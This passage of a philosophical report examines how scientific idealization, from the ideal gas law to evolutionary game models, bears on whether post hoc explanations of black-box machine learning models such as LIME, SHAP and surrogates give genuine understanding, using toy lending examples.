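2. *Assume that the molecules don't interact.* Each molecule can then be anywhere in the container, whatever the others are doing. It contributes a factor of V, so Z = V^N f(T)^N, where f depends only on temperature.
3. *Find the pressure.* P is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with V. That rate is N/V, which gives PV = NkT.

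Without the false assumption in step 2, physicists get the virial expansion instead:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C interactions among three, and so on. If a fixed amount of gas has plenty of room, V is large and the added terms almost vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. In a tightly compressed gas they don't vanish, and the law fails. Van der Waals's equation does better there:

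P = NkT/(V − Nb) − aN²/V².

The constant b corrects for the space the molecules take up, and a for their attraction to one another. The table shows the results of both equations for 28 grams of nitrogen at 27 °C, with textbook values for a and b.

| Volume | Pressure, ideal gas law | Pressure, van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.997 bar |
| 0.131 litres | 190 bar | 190 bar |
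| 0.08 litres | 312 bar | 390 bar |

The ideal gas law works well under the conditions in the first row and breaks down under those in the third. In the second row, it gives the right pressure only by coincidence. According to van der Waals's equation, attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure at that volume by 80 bar, and the molecules' size raises it by 80 bar. The ideal gas law ignores both effects, which cancel out, so anyone who concluded from the match that they were negligible would be wrong.

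### Distorting only what makes no difference

Michael Strevens has the strictest account of what scientists may distort. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) says that a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the outcome, or at least makes it very likely. One finds that story by removing details from a fuller one.

1. Start with a true and detailed account of the causes, from which the outcome follows.
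2. Take out one factor, or replace it with something vaguer. For a window broken by a brick, "at nine metres per second" might become "fast enough to break glass".
3. If the outcome still follows, leave the detail out. If it doesn't, put the detail back.
4. Stop when nothing more can go. The factors that remain are the difference-makers.

This is close to the deletion method for finding a minimal sufficient set of features, but it starts from causes, so it leaves out the birth-control pills in Salmon's example.

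Scientists may give false values only to factors that step 3 has removed. They may do this to the forces between molecules when explaining why a thin gas roughly obeys Boyle's law, under which doubling the volume halves the pressure. They may not do it when explaining the nitrogen's pressure of 190 bar, because that pressure can't be derived without specifying the forces. The forces therefore made a difference, even though setting them to zero happens to give the right number.

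Strevens gives two reasons for stating a falsehood about a factor instead of leaving it out. The falsehood can simplify the calculation, and scientists can also use it to tell their audience that the factor is irrelevant, which the audience might not have expected. When physicists treat molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide, they signal that collisions don't matter to Boyle's law. But collisions are irrelevant only to how the pressure of a gas in equilibrium varies with its volume. They help the gas reach equilibrium in the first place, and the derivation assumes that it has.

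Some factors are harder to remove than others. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens discusses the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which persists where malaria is common because a single copy gives resistance to malaria. Mutation and *genetic drift*, the effect of chance on which genes get passed on, play no part in that explanation. A biologist can remove mutation by setting its probability to zero, but no single number represents drift, so biologists remove it by assuming an infinite population. Suppose each member of the next generation has a 60% chance of carrying some trait. With ten members, the actual share typically misses 60% by about 15 percentage points, and with a thousand by about 1.5. As the population grows without limit, the gap approaches zero.

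Not everyone agrees that this is a falsehood. *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, a philosopher's response to a critic, treats infinity here as a mathematical tool for eliminating chance, which doesn't misrepresent any population as infinite. Someone still has to decide whether chance is safe to eliminate.

### Distorting real causes to expose a pattern

Potochnik thinks Strevens's limit is too strict. In her view, scientists can understand a phenomenon by grasping one causal pattern that it fits, and they may distort even difference-makers that obscure that pattern.

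One of her examples is food sharing among vampire bats. When a bat fails to find blood one night, another bat may feed it by regurgitating part of its own meal. This is puzzling because natural selection ought to favour bats that take meals and never give any. Biologists have explained it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, but both do better over time by cooperating.

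Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bat loses 1 by giving a meal and gains 3 by receiving one, that each of two bats can feed the other whenever they meet, and that after each meeting there is a 90% chance of another. Some bats play tit-for-tat, sharing at first and then copying whatever their partner did last time. Two such bats each gain 2 per meeting, or 20 over an average of ten meetings. A bat that always refuses gains 3 from its first meeting with a tit-for-tat player, which loses 1, and neither gains or loses anything afterwards. If a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat, those bats average 20p − (1 − p) and the refusers average 3p. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when p exceeds 1/18.

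To show that the more successful strategy spreads, the model needs two more assumptions, both false. It assumes that bats reproduce asexually, so offspring inherit a parent's strategy exactly, and that the population is infinite, so no strategy dies out by chance. Inheritance and chance can both affect whether a trait becomes common, so the model may well distort real difference-makers.

Potochnik accepts a false assumption only when its distance from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and what the model is meant to help people understand. Assuming an infinite population is fine for studying how selection favours a trait, even if drift had some influence, as long as it didn't swamp selection. The assumption is never acceptable in a study of drift. If the aim is to represent every important influence on the trait, whether the assumption is acceptable depends on how much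 drift mattered.

The pattern must also be present in the phenomenon, and the bats are a less clear example of this than they seem. Gerald Carter, in *Modeling the evolution and formation of animal friendship*, notes that animal friendships violate assumptions of the classic game-theory models and calls for models with more realistic decision-making. *Co-option and the evolution of food sharing in vampire bats* reviews evidence that sharing began as an extension of maternal care and only later brought reciprocal benefits. If so, the game may help explain why sharing persists, but it is the wrong explanation of how it began.

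Catherine Elgin also defends what she calls "felicitous falsehoods" and is often grouped with Potochnik, but Potochnik reads her as agreeing with Strevens that scientists may not distort difference-makers. Elgin holds that a claim need only be true enough, meaning that its divergence from the truth is negligible for the job it does. The assumption that molecules don't interact is acceptable as a device for deriving the gas law, but it would fail as a central claim about what gases are made of.

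Potochnik also criticizes Elgin's later view that an acceptable claim must belong to a set of commitments that fit together. Physicists assume there are no forces between molecules when they use the ideal gas law, and assume there are when they use van der Waals's equation, sometimes for the same gas. They don't seem to need the two assumptions to fit together.

How much Strevens and Potochnik disagree depends on how one states the outcome to be explained. If the question is why selection favours sharing, drift makes no difference to the answer, and Strevens too can accept the assumption of an infinite population. If the question is why sharing became universal in one particular colony, drift may have mattered, and if it did, Strevens can't accept that assumption, though Potochnik sometimes can. Making the question precise removes much of their disagreement, but not all of it. Potochnik allows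 the ideal gas law to explain a pressure that differs somewhat from its prediction because of forces between molecules, whereas Strevens's test would require including those forces if the outcome were the exact pressure.

A more radical objection applies to any account that sorts a model into accurate and distorted parts. Collin Rice argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many of the best scientific models can't be divided this way, because their false assumptions affect all of the mathematics. The gas law partly supports this objection, since the assumption in step 2 shapes the partition function from which everything else follows. But physicists can still vary that assumption and see what changes, as the virial expansion shows. Where nobody can vary an assumption and see the effect, it is hard to see how anyone could apply Strevens's test.

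### Three kinds of idealization, three ideals

Weisberg doubts that one rule covers every case. He distinguishes three practices by how scientists justify them and by their ideals, meaning the goals that a representation should serve.

- *Galilean idealization* makes a problem tractable. The ideal is still a complete and accurate account, so scientists should remove the distortions as their methods and computers improve.
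- *Minimalist idealization* isolates the few causes that matter most. More computing power is no reason to add the rest back. Strevens's account belongs here.
- *Multiple-model idealization* uses several models with incompatible assumptions, because no single model can be as simple, general and precise as scientists would like.

The same false assumption can be a different kind of idealization depending on why a scientist makes it. A physicist who neglects molecular forces only because the calculation is hard is idealizing in the Galilean way, and ought to switch to a better equation when a computer can handle it. There is no reason to switch if the physicist neglects those forces to show that they don't matter.

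The Galilean justification assumes that scientists could, at least in principle, replace the distortion with something more realistic. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have idealized this process of *de-idealization*. Scientists rarely return to a fully realistic model. Luo and Chua accept looser checks, made within a model, between models or by measurement. Their account seems to fit the gas law, since van der Waals's equation is more realistic but still idealized.

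### Whether the falsehood adds understanding

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the falsehoods in an idealized explanation are only a convenience, and that its true parts produce all the understanding. Their argument has three steps, illustrated here with the gas law.

1. *Downplaying.* The assumption of no interactions makes the calculation easier and the irrelevance of the forces more noticeable. That is a convenience.
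2. *De-idealizing.* The virial expansion leads to the same conclusion about irrelevance without the false assumption, though with more effort.
3. *Demythologizing.* The idealization was right about the forces only because the added terms do vanish in a thin gas. Had they not vanished, it would have marked a relevant factor as irrelevant.

Sullivan and Khalifa deny that a falsehood has value as knowledge just because people might never have noticed the irrelevance without it. They give a deliberately silly example in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no bearing on gases only by believing that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but nobody would credit it with any value as knowledge.

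They treat Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in the same way. Schelling put two types of agent on a checkerboard and let them move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type, and the board ended up segregated. The model leaves out the money people pay to move and the laws that enforced segregation in cities such as Baltimore. Later models with preferences taken from surveys supported Schelling's idea that such preferences contribute to segregation. If the evidence had shown instead that racist institutions and prejudice accounted for all segregation, his model would have identified no actual cause and would have shown at most how segregation could happen. Sullivan reports in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that this is a common reading of the model anyway.

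Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, replies that idealizations help because they are false. Adding the genetics of a cooperative trait to a game-theory model makes it more accurate, but the model then covers fewer cases and hides a pattern that holds for both bacteria and governments. She also notes that scientists keep idealized explanations even when better approximations are available, which would be odd if they sought only truth.

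The second point shows that idealizations are useful, which Sullivan and Khalifa don't deny. The first is stronger, but they could answer that a true statement is just as general, namely that cooperation tends to spread wherever strategies multiply roughly in line with their success. This covers bacteria and governments without assuming that anything is infinite or asexual. But Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the existing examples can be read their way, and that anyone who wants to give falsehoods a larger role has to produce a better example.

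The dispute matters less than it seems for deciding what scientists may distort, because Potochnik agrees that an idealized model should be approximately true of what it explains, even though its assumptions needn't be.

### A cut-off at five kilometres

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with an idealization that failed. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used a model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. The cut-off reduced computation but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and it was later removed. The model's falsity can't be the whole problem, since the gas law relies on a falsehood too.

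Suppose that roads deposit 30 units of nitrogen within 5 km and 20 beyond, and farms deposit 15 within 5 km and 25 beyond. Roads are then responsible for 50 units and farms for 40. If a model applies the 5 km cut-off only to roads, it counts 30 units from roads and 40 from farms, so farms appear to be the larger polluter.

| Account | A falsehood is illegitimate if | The cut-off, when used to compare roads with farms |
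|---|---|---|
| Strevens | it distorts a difference-maker | fails, because distant road deposits change the comparison |
| Potochnik | its distance from the truth is significant for its role and the model's purpose | fails, though it might pass in a study of land beside a motorway |
| Elgin | its divergence from the truth isn't negligible for the job it does | fails, because 20 units out of 50 isn't negligible |
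| Weisberg, Galilean | scientists keep it when they could do without it | passes until a longer calculation is feasible |
| Weisberg, minimalist | it distorts one of the main causes | fails, for the same reason as with Strevens |
| Weisberg, multiple-model | someone uses the model for a purpose that needs a different one | fails, unless another model handles the comparison |
| Sullivan and Khalifa | it offers a conclusion that a more accurate inference would not support | fails, because the longer calculation reverses the ranking |

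Weisberg describes practices more than he prohibits them, and for him the conditions on idealizing follow from the ideals. The Galilean condition is the weakest. It gives RIVM a reason to remove the cut-off eventually, but not to keep the model out of decisions about farms until then.

Applying the same cut-off to both sources would still have distorted the comparison. With a 5 km limit on both, the invented figures become 30 units for roads and 15 for farms, which makes roads look twice as bad when the true ratio is five to four. A cut-off is harmless to the comparison only if it removes a negligible amount or the same proportion from each source, and the modellers can't know whether it does without estimating what lies beyond it.

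## The argument that explanations of black-box models are idealizations

Surrogates and attributions misdescribe black-box models, much as the ideal gas law misdescribes gases. Some philosophers think this comparison can answer Rudin's (2018) objection, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong."

### Why an explanation would have to be wrong

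Rudin argues that if a readable explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation instead. So if they still need the black box, the explanation must misdescribe it somewhere.

Rudin adds that a surrogate which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People who can't tell which cases the surrogate gets wrong can't trust the explanation, or the black box it is supposed to make trustworthy.

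Even near-perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, because the surrogate might use different features from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's outputs, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, since age and criminal history correlate with race. Rudin would rather call surrogate models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

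The redundancy argument proves less than its wording suggests. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that must match the black box on every input in the domain of interest. The and-or rule is such a surrogate for lending software that adds up points. Rudin could answer that the lender should replace the software with this rule. That is good advice, but the rule still predicts every decision correctly, and an applicant can't choose which program the lender runs. Like the similar arguments of Páez and of Jacovi and Goldberg, the redundancy argument also doesn't apply to narrower claims about the model.

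A 10% error rate does less harm when people know where the errors are. The rule "approve if x1 = 1" is wrong about one of the toy lender's eight applicants, an error rate of 12.5%. Anyone who knows that the exception is (1,0,0), the applicant with an income and nothing else, can use the rule to predict the other seven decisions, while someone who knows only the error rate can't be sure about any of them.

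### The charge of rationalization

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post hoc explanations of a medical AI's predictions are "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind them. They say a doctor who reads one gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works.

Their remedy differs from Rudin's. For most diagnosis and treatment, they would accept a black box without any explanation if clinical trials show it is safe and effective, just as doctors already prescribe approved drugs while knowing little about the trials behind them. They would insist on a readable model where fairness is at stake, for example in deciding which patients get scarce dialysis machines.

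The philosopher Will Fleisher calls the shared complaint the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises.

1. The explanation is a model that doesn't compute the same function as the black box.
2. Its outputs don't always agree with those of the black box.
3. An explanation with both defects probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is that these explanations don't give significant understanding. The critics themselves go further and claim that the understanding is fake. Fleisher chose the milder conclusion because it is easier to defend, which leaves a stronger argument to answer.

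Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If "function" is taken literally, the first premise adds nothing to the second, because two models compute different functions exactly when they disagree on some input. The first makes a separate point only if "function" means the procedure by which the model gets its answer, which seems to be what worries the critics. In that sense, the and-or rule computes a different function from the model it explains, even though the two agree on every input.

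Fleisher replies by disputing the third premise. Fleisher proposes that people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation containing information about relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how one thing changes when somebody alters another. The gas law gives such information even though it has both defects, since its derivation misdescribes molecules and its predictions fail for a tightly compressed gas. The game-theory model of food sharing among vampire bats also has both defects.

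These examples show that the two defects don't rule out understanding. But the third premise is qualified by "probably", and it is about explanations of black boxes, not models in general. The surrogate that predicts the lender's decisions from employment has both defects too, and applicants would learn something false from it. So Fleisher still has to show that explanations like LIME's are more like the gas law than like that surrogate.

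### Three signs of idealization in LIME

To support this, Fleisher looks in LIME for three benefits that idealizations bring to scientific models: simplification, flagging and focus. He treats their presence as evidence rather than proof, and only if the explanation also has the usual features of a good model, such as accurate predictions.

*Simplification* is easy to find in LIME, which produces a linear equation that a person could work out on paper and can present the result as a bar chart. Fleisher concedes that this is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can invent a simple model that is false. The surrogate that refuses every applicant, for example, is simpler than LIME's.

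Strevens describes *flagging*, in which scientists give a factor an obviously false value to signal that it makes no difference. Fleisher sees the same device in LIME, which gives unimportant features a weight of zero and greys out the unimportant parts of a picture.

The device works only if readers know that the value is false. Everyone who uses the gas law knows that real molecules interact, but an applicant who sees a zero next to "savings" doesn't know that the zero is false. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), LIME with the heavier complexity penalty gives 0.89x1, with zeros for savings and the guarantor. The lender would refuse this applicant if both were missing, so the zeros are misleading about the pair. The applicant will probably take them to mean that only income counts. The zeros also partly reflect the choice of penalty, since they disappear under the lighter one.

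Even readers who recognise LIME's zero weight for a feature as a simplification learn something true from it only if the feature makes no difference. Physicists can use the virial expansion to check the corresponding assumption in the ideal gas law. But LIME's zero comes from the same fit that the critics distrust, so using it as evidence that LIME has found the features that make a difference assumes what the critics deny.

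One of Fleisher's examples shows the value of checking an explanation. LIME's explanation greyed out the animal and kept the snow in the background, revealing that a classifier used the snow to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues could tell that LIME was right because they had created this flaw deliberately, by choosing training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A developer with an ordinary classifier would need another check, such as pasting the animal onto a new background.

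*Focus* means leaving out some real causes so that a pattern of interest stands out, as the bat model does by ignoring genetics. LIME gives most weight to small changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can use the information that a slightly higher income would help, but not advice that would require an enormous change in existing debts.

Whether LIME finds the pattern the applicant needs depends on how it alters the input. Take the refused applicant (1,0,0), with zeros standing in for missing facts. The only fact LIME can switch off is income, so every altered copy is either (1,0,0) or (0,0,0). The lender refuses both, and no fact gets any weight, although savings or a guarantor would have brought approval. Now let LIME change facts in both directions, halving the weight of a copy for each changed fact. The fit becomes

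g(x) = −0.30 + 0.56x1 + 0.44x2 + 0.44x3.

Adding either savings or a guarantor now raises g from 0.26 to 0.70. This version gives the applicant what they need, though its largest weight is on the income they already have.

Both versions ignore part of what the lender's model does, so focus alone doesn't make an explanation good. Someone has to say which pattern the recipient needs and check that it is in the model. Fleisher accepts the first requirement in the conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022), where the right idealization depends on the black box and the audience.

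Another difference from science is that nobody chooses most of LIME's distortions. Its designers chose a linear form, but no one chose to give savings a weight of zero for this applicant. Potochnik's definition might still count the zero as an idealization, since it covers assumptions that scientists make without caring whether they are true. However, a physicist can explain why it is safe to neglect molecular forces, but perhaps no one at the lender can explain why it is safe to neglect savings.

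### Checking the explanation against the model

Fleisher anticipates the worry that explanations may be just-so stories, since we don't understand the black box well enough to catch their mistakes. Fleisher replies that scientists are in the same position. They have access to the evolution of bats only through models, and they trust a model when it predicts well and has other virtues. On this view, we should judge explanations of black boxes by the same standards.

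This understates how well an explanation of a black box can be checked. Anyone with access to the model can run it on a new input, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats with one gene changed. A zero weight therefore amounts to a prediction that changing the feature won't change the output, and a few queries will test it. For (1,1,1), running the model on the same input without savings or a guarantor is enough to show that 0.89x1 is wrong.

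The test justifies trusting the explanation, whether or not anyone calls it an idealization. LIME can still help by suggesting which features to test and by summarizing many results in one short formula.

Fleisher also concedes that many present uses of these methods lack good support, because the methods disagree with one another and can be manipulated. He concludes only that there is no objection to them in principle. In *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, a Central New York Humanities Corridor talk from April 2023, Fleisher argued that the idealization view can "partially alleviate" the disagreement. Physicists use incompatible models of the same gas for different purposes, but a hospital with three conflicting rankings of features still has to work out which purpose each ranking suits.

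### When a person is owed the reason

Fleisher sets a stricter standard for explanations given to people whom a decision harms. Someone who loses a loan, a job or their freedom is owed a justification, and the reasons in it must be true. If a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, low income must be what drove the decision.

So the idealization defence doesn't excuse a false reason in a credit notice. It could excuse the linear form of the surrogate behind the notice, as long as the reasons given to the applicant are correct. Fleisher suggests that explanations aimed at genuine understanding will meet this condition, but that doesn't follow. On Fleisher's account, people can gain understanding from a partly false model, so somebody has to check that the false part isn't the stated reason.

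Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, give an example of an explanation that fails because it doesn't state the real reason. A manager rejects an upgrade and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the upgrade would affect their own role. Even if the budget is a good reason to say no, a colleague who finds the money will get the same answer, so the stated reason doesn't help the colleague decide what to do next.

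Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend post hoc explanations, mostly by pointing to the results of using them. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that we rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often can't report how they reached a judgment.

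The radiology result is good evidence that heatmaps can help doctors, though Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people defer more to machines or made joint performance worse. The result is weaker evidence that heatmaps provide understanding, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmap, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would also improve decisions. If the goal is accuracy, Babic and colleagues can agree to the use of heatmaps that pass a clinical trial without accepting them as explanations.

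### Toy surrogates

Páez agrees with Fleisher that false models can give understanding, but doubts that they do so by being idealizations. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses global surrogates simple enough for people without training to follow, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. These resemble the toy models of science, such as Schelling's checkerboard. Páez argues that these surrogates fit neither of two standard kinds of idealization.

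Surrogate models aren't Galilean idealizations, because nobody plans to remove their distortions later. A surrogate without distortions would be the black box again, as Rudin's argument also implies. Nor are they minimalist idealizations, which Páez calls Aristotelian, because those must identify the real difference-makers. Surrogate methods can produce many equally accurate models that use different features, and Páez holds that there is no known ground truth for choosing between them.

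The second argument goes too far. The existence of many good surrogates shows that agreement on recorded cases can't identify the difference-makers, but it doesn't show that no surrogate identifies them. A surrogate's target is the black box, so the difference-makers are the features that affect the black box's output. A rule that uses employment fits the lender's records as well as one that uses income, but a query that changes only the applicant's employment shows which rule is right about the model.

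Páez's examples also support Rudin's position more than they support the use of surrogates. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which Jung and colleagues developed with 165,000 cases. It uses only age and earlier failures to appear in court, but it did as well as a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that used 64 features. Another is a list of rules for predicting strokes, by a team that included Rudin. Both models learn directly from the data instead of imitating a black box, so they are readable replacements for one. Only the third example, a decision tree for diabetes risk that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest, is a surrogate in the usual sense, and it performed worse than the forest.

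Páez treats a surrogate as a tool rather than an idealization. On his account, people understand the black box through the surrogate if they can use it to predict what the model will do, work out what would have happened with other inputs, and get the result they want. The surrogate must approximate the model reasonably well, and its makers must test it on its intended users. Few researchers run such tests. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

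User studies have had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite one in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, cites two others. In the first, heatmaps helped people very little in predicting an image classifier's output. In the second, counterfactuals did no better than no explanation, while rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict new advice. Páez concludes that methods like LIME show which features mattered but not why, and that people first need to understand the model as a whole. If Páez is right, Fleisher chose an unpromising example. However, the success of simple queries about the lender suggests that people can learn something useful about one decision without that understanding.

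The test of use is a better standard than popularity or trust, and it is stricter than Páez's phrase "true enough" might suggest. The employment surrogate passes as long as people use it only to predict recorded cases, but it fails once an applicant acts on it. To get the result they want, people need true beliefs about what happens when they change something, even if the rest of the surrogate is false.

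### Explanations in scientific discovery

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) argues for using these methods in research, where scientists use a model to learn about the world and can test the hypotheses they draw from it. Oh replies to Rudin that a false explanation can still have value if its users know where and how it departs from the truth. Users cannot learn this from LIME's zeros.

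Oh calls the principle *bounded factivity*, meaning truth within stated limits, but admits having no measure of it. Researchers still need to work out which limits are sufficient and how to check them. Until they do, the reply to Rudin describes what a good explanation would need more than it shows that current methods meet that need.

Oh also argues that readable models and post hoc explanations are in the same position, since a readable model simplifies the world just as an explanation simplifies a black box. But people can still see how a readable model reached its decision, even if it misrepresents the world and the decision may be bad as a result, whereas they may also be wrong about the basis of a black box's decision if the surrogate misrepresents the black box.

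The strongest part of the defence is a case study. Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue and used heatmaps and similar methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied less on the insulin-producing cells usually implicated in the disease than on other hormone-producing cells and nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

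Here researchers used the explanation to decide where to look, and the measurements supported the finding. Babic and colleagues accept this use, since they agree that approximations to a black box can help researchers form hypotheses. They object to regulators who would require explanations before approving a device, so the two sides are closer on research than their papers' titles suggest.

### A model of a model

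Even a perfect explanation of a black box might teach us little about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, adopt Fleisher's description of an explanation as a model of a model. A scientist may have a reliable model, whose predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation of that model. Using three cases, Oh and Jin argue that these together don't show how the phenomenon works, because checking for reliability and faithfulness doesn't involve comparing the model's structure with the phenomenon's.

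1. *The model relies on a clue that fails elsewhere.* DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed them using the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and swapping those letters between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The letters predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. In new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.
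2. *The clue holds everywhere that anyone tests.* A patient's position in the X-ray may be such a clue. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a network that reads position and one that reads disease make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and they would have to know enough about the disease to arrange that.
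3. *The model is right about every possible input.* Two models can still produce the same outputs in different ways, as the lender's two programs do. Only one may work as the phenomenon works. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, so a scientist who picks the right one on those grounds is merely lucky.

Fleisher's claim is about understanding the black box, so none of this refutes it. It does block a further inference that scientists are tempted to make, from what the model relies on to what causes the disease. Building causal assumptions into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because any causal knowledge the model then yields comes from those assumptions.

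Oh and Jin set a demanding standard. They argue that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a belief about structure, since both could hold while the belief was false. But good evidence is often compatible with a false conclusion. A reliable model has passed tests that many rivals with the wrong structure would have failed, and this could make its structure somewhat more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how many wrong structures would have passed the same tests, which scientists can judge only from what they know about the phenomenon.

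Oh and Jin allow explanations to supply hypotheses if something outside the model supports them, such as established theory or an experiment. The diabetes study meets this condition for its claim about distance, because the researchers measured the tissue. Neither the network nor the measurements can establish whether the nearby fat cells contribute to the disease, which is a causal question.

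## Whether idealization has norms of its own

If explanations of black-box models are idealizations, people still need a way to tell good ones from bad. Sullivan holds that the norms of explanation are "distinct from the norms and ideals that govern idealization", and cites Watson and colleagues' sufficiency as an example of the former. If she is right, an explanation could meet every norm on the existing lists and still be a bad idealization, or fail several and still be a good one.

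### The SIDEs framework

Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, has four phases. An idealization succeeds only if it meets the standard of each phase and the phases fit together.

1. *Purpose.* The developer states what the explanation is for in a given setting. It may be for understanding a decision, or for something ethical, such as telling people how to reverse it.
2. *Practice.* The developer states which kind of idealization the method uses, such as one of Weisberg's three, and what justifies that kind for this purpose.
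3. *Ideals and rules.* The ideals are the values behind the practice, and the rules turn them into tests. The ideals of minimalist idealization are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
4. *Presentation to users.* User studies show whether people know what the explanation is for and where it departs from the model.

Sullivan takes as a working hypothesis that current methods aim at minimalist idealization, and she finds problems in every phase. For example, LIME's stated purpose was to establish users' trust. But patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only once they know the reasoning. An explanation that suits one kind of trust may not suit the other.

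Some defenders of counterfactual explanations say they can't be false, because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan answers that a counterfactual method still has to select a few changes from many possible ones, and that this selection depends on a view about which differences matter.

She ran no experiments, so her verdict is qualitative. She describes the result both as a risk of failure and as "widespread idealization failure", and the evidence supports the milder description. Part of that evidence, the figure of 85% agreement, comes from one dataset and one level of complexity. The verdict also depends on the working hypothesis, because a method that fails as a minimalist idealization might succeed as another kind.

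### Map, elimination and probability

Sullivan proposes three rules for the third phase. Let b be the black box, e the explanation, and I the set of features that e treats as irrelevant. As before, x∖Y is the input x without the features in Y.

- *Map*: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: b(x∖Y) = b(x) for every subset Y of I.
- *Prob*: the probability that one of the other rules holds is greater than a threshold t.

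Sullivan objects that map ignores which features the explanation calls relevant. Elimination, which she bases on Strevens's procedure for removing factors, takes this into account, and a developer can check it for one decision at a time. She thinks prob may suit people debugging a model, but not users who want the actual reason for a decision. Even a probability of 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim.

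For the toy lender f, the surrogate "approve if x1 = 1" fails the map norm because of a single applicant, (1,0,0). LIME's shorter explanation of the approved applicant (1,1,1) is 0.89x1, which treats savings and the guarantor as irrelevant. This explanation fails the elimination norm because f would refuse this applicant if both were missing.

Applying the rules to real methods raises questions that Sullivan doesn't discuss, such as whether "every subset" includes the whole of I. It has to. Otherwise 0.89x1 would pass, because f still approves (1,1,1) when only savings or only the guarantor is missing.

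It is also unclear what the probability in prob ranges over. Sullivan's formula requires P(rule(x)) > t for each input x. But a surrogate either matches a deterministic model on a given input or doesn't, so the probability of map for that input is 1 or 0, and prob requires perfect agreement after all. Prob is useful only if it concerns the share of inputs on which the surrogate matches the model, and Sullivan's remarks about accuracy rates suggest she means this.

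It is also unclear what e(x) means for a method that produces a new explanation for every input. Sullivan says SHAP fails map. But by the efficiency axiom, exact Shapley values and the baseline output always add up to the model's output for that input. If e(x) is that sum, SHAP satisfies map for every model. If e is one explanation applied to every input, SHAP usually fails. For example, a rule that adds up the shares for (1,1,1) and approves at one half or more would wrongly approve (1,0,0), because income's share alone is 2/3.

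### How close the rules are to the norms of explanation

Sullivan doesn't compare her rules one by one with the norms that explanation researchers already use. The comparison below is this report's own, and it counts against her thesis.

Map is perfect global fidelity, and its probabilistic version is ordinary global fidelity with a pass mark.

Elimination falls between two kinds of sufficiency in strictness. Logical sufficiency lets the other features take any value, while elimination lets each take only its original value or the baseline. A retention test that permits no fall in the score covers only the case where all the other features are set to the baseline at once. So a logically sufficient set always passes elimination, and a set that passes elimination always passes this retention test.

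Two more toy lenders show that neither implication holds in reverse. Lender h looks at whether applicants have an income (x1), whether they claim to have savings (x2), and whether their bank confirms the savings (x3). It treats a mismatch between the last two as a sign of fraud, so it approves when x1 = 1 and x2 = x3. Lender k looks at income (x1) and the number of missed payments (x2), which can be 0, 1 or 2. It approves when x1 = 1 and x2 is not 2.

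| Lender, applicant and features kept | Retention test | Elimination | Share of possible removals that keep the output | Logical sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, (1,1,1), income | Fails | Fails | 3/4 | Fails |
| f, (1,1,1), income and savings | Passes | Passes | 1 | Passes |
| h, (1,1,1), income | Passes | Fails | 1/2 | Fails |
| k, (1,1), income | Passes | Passes | 1 | Fails |

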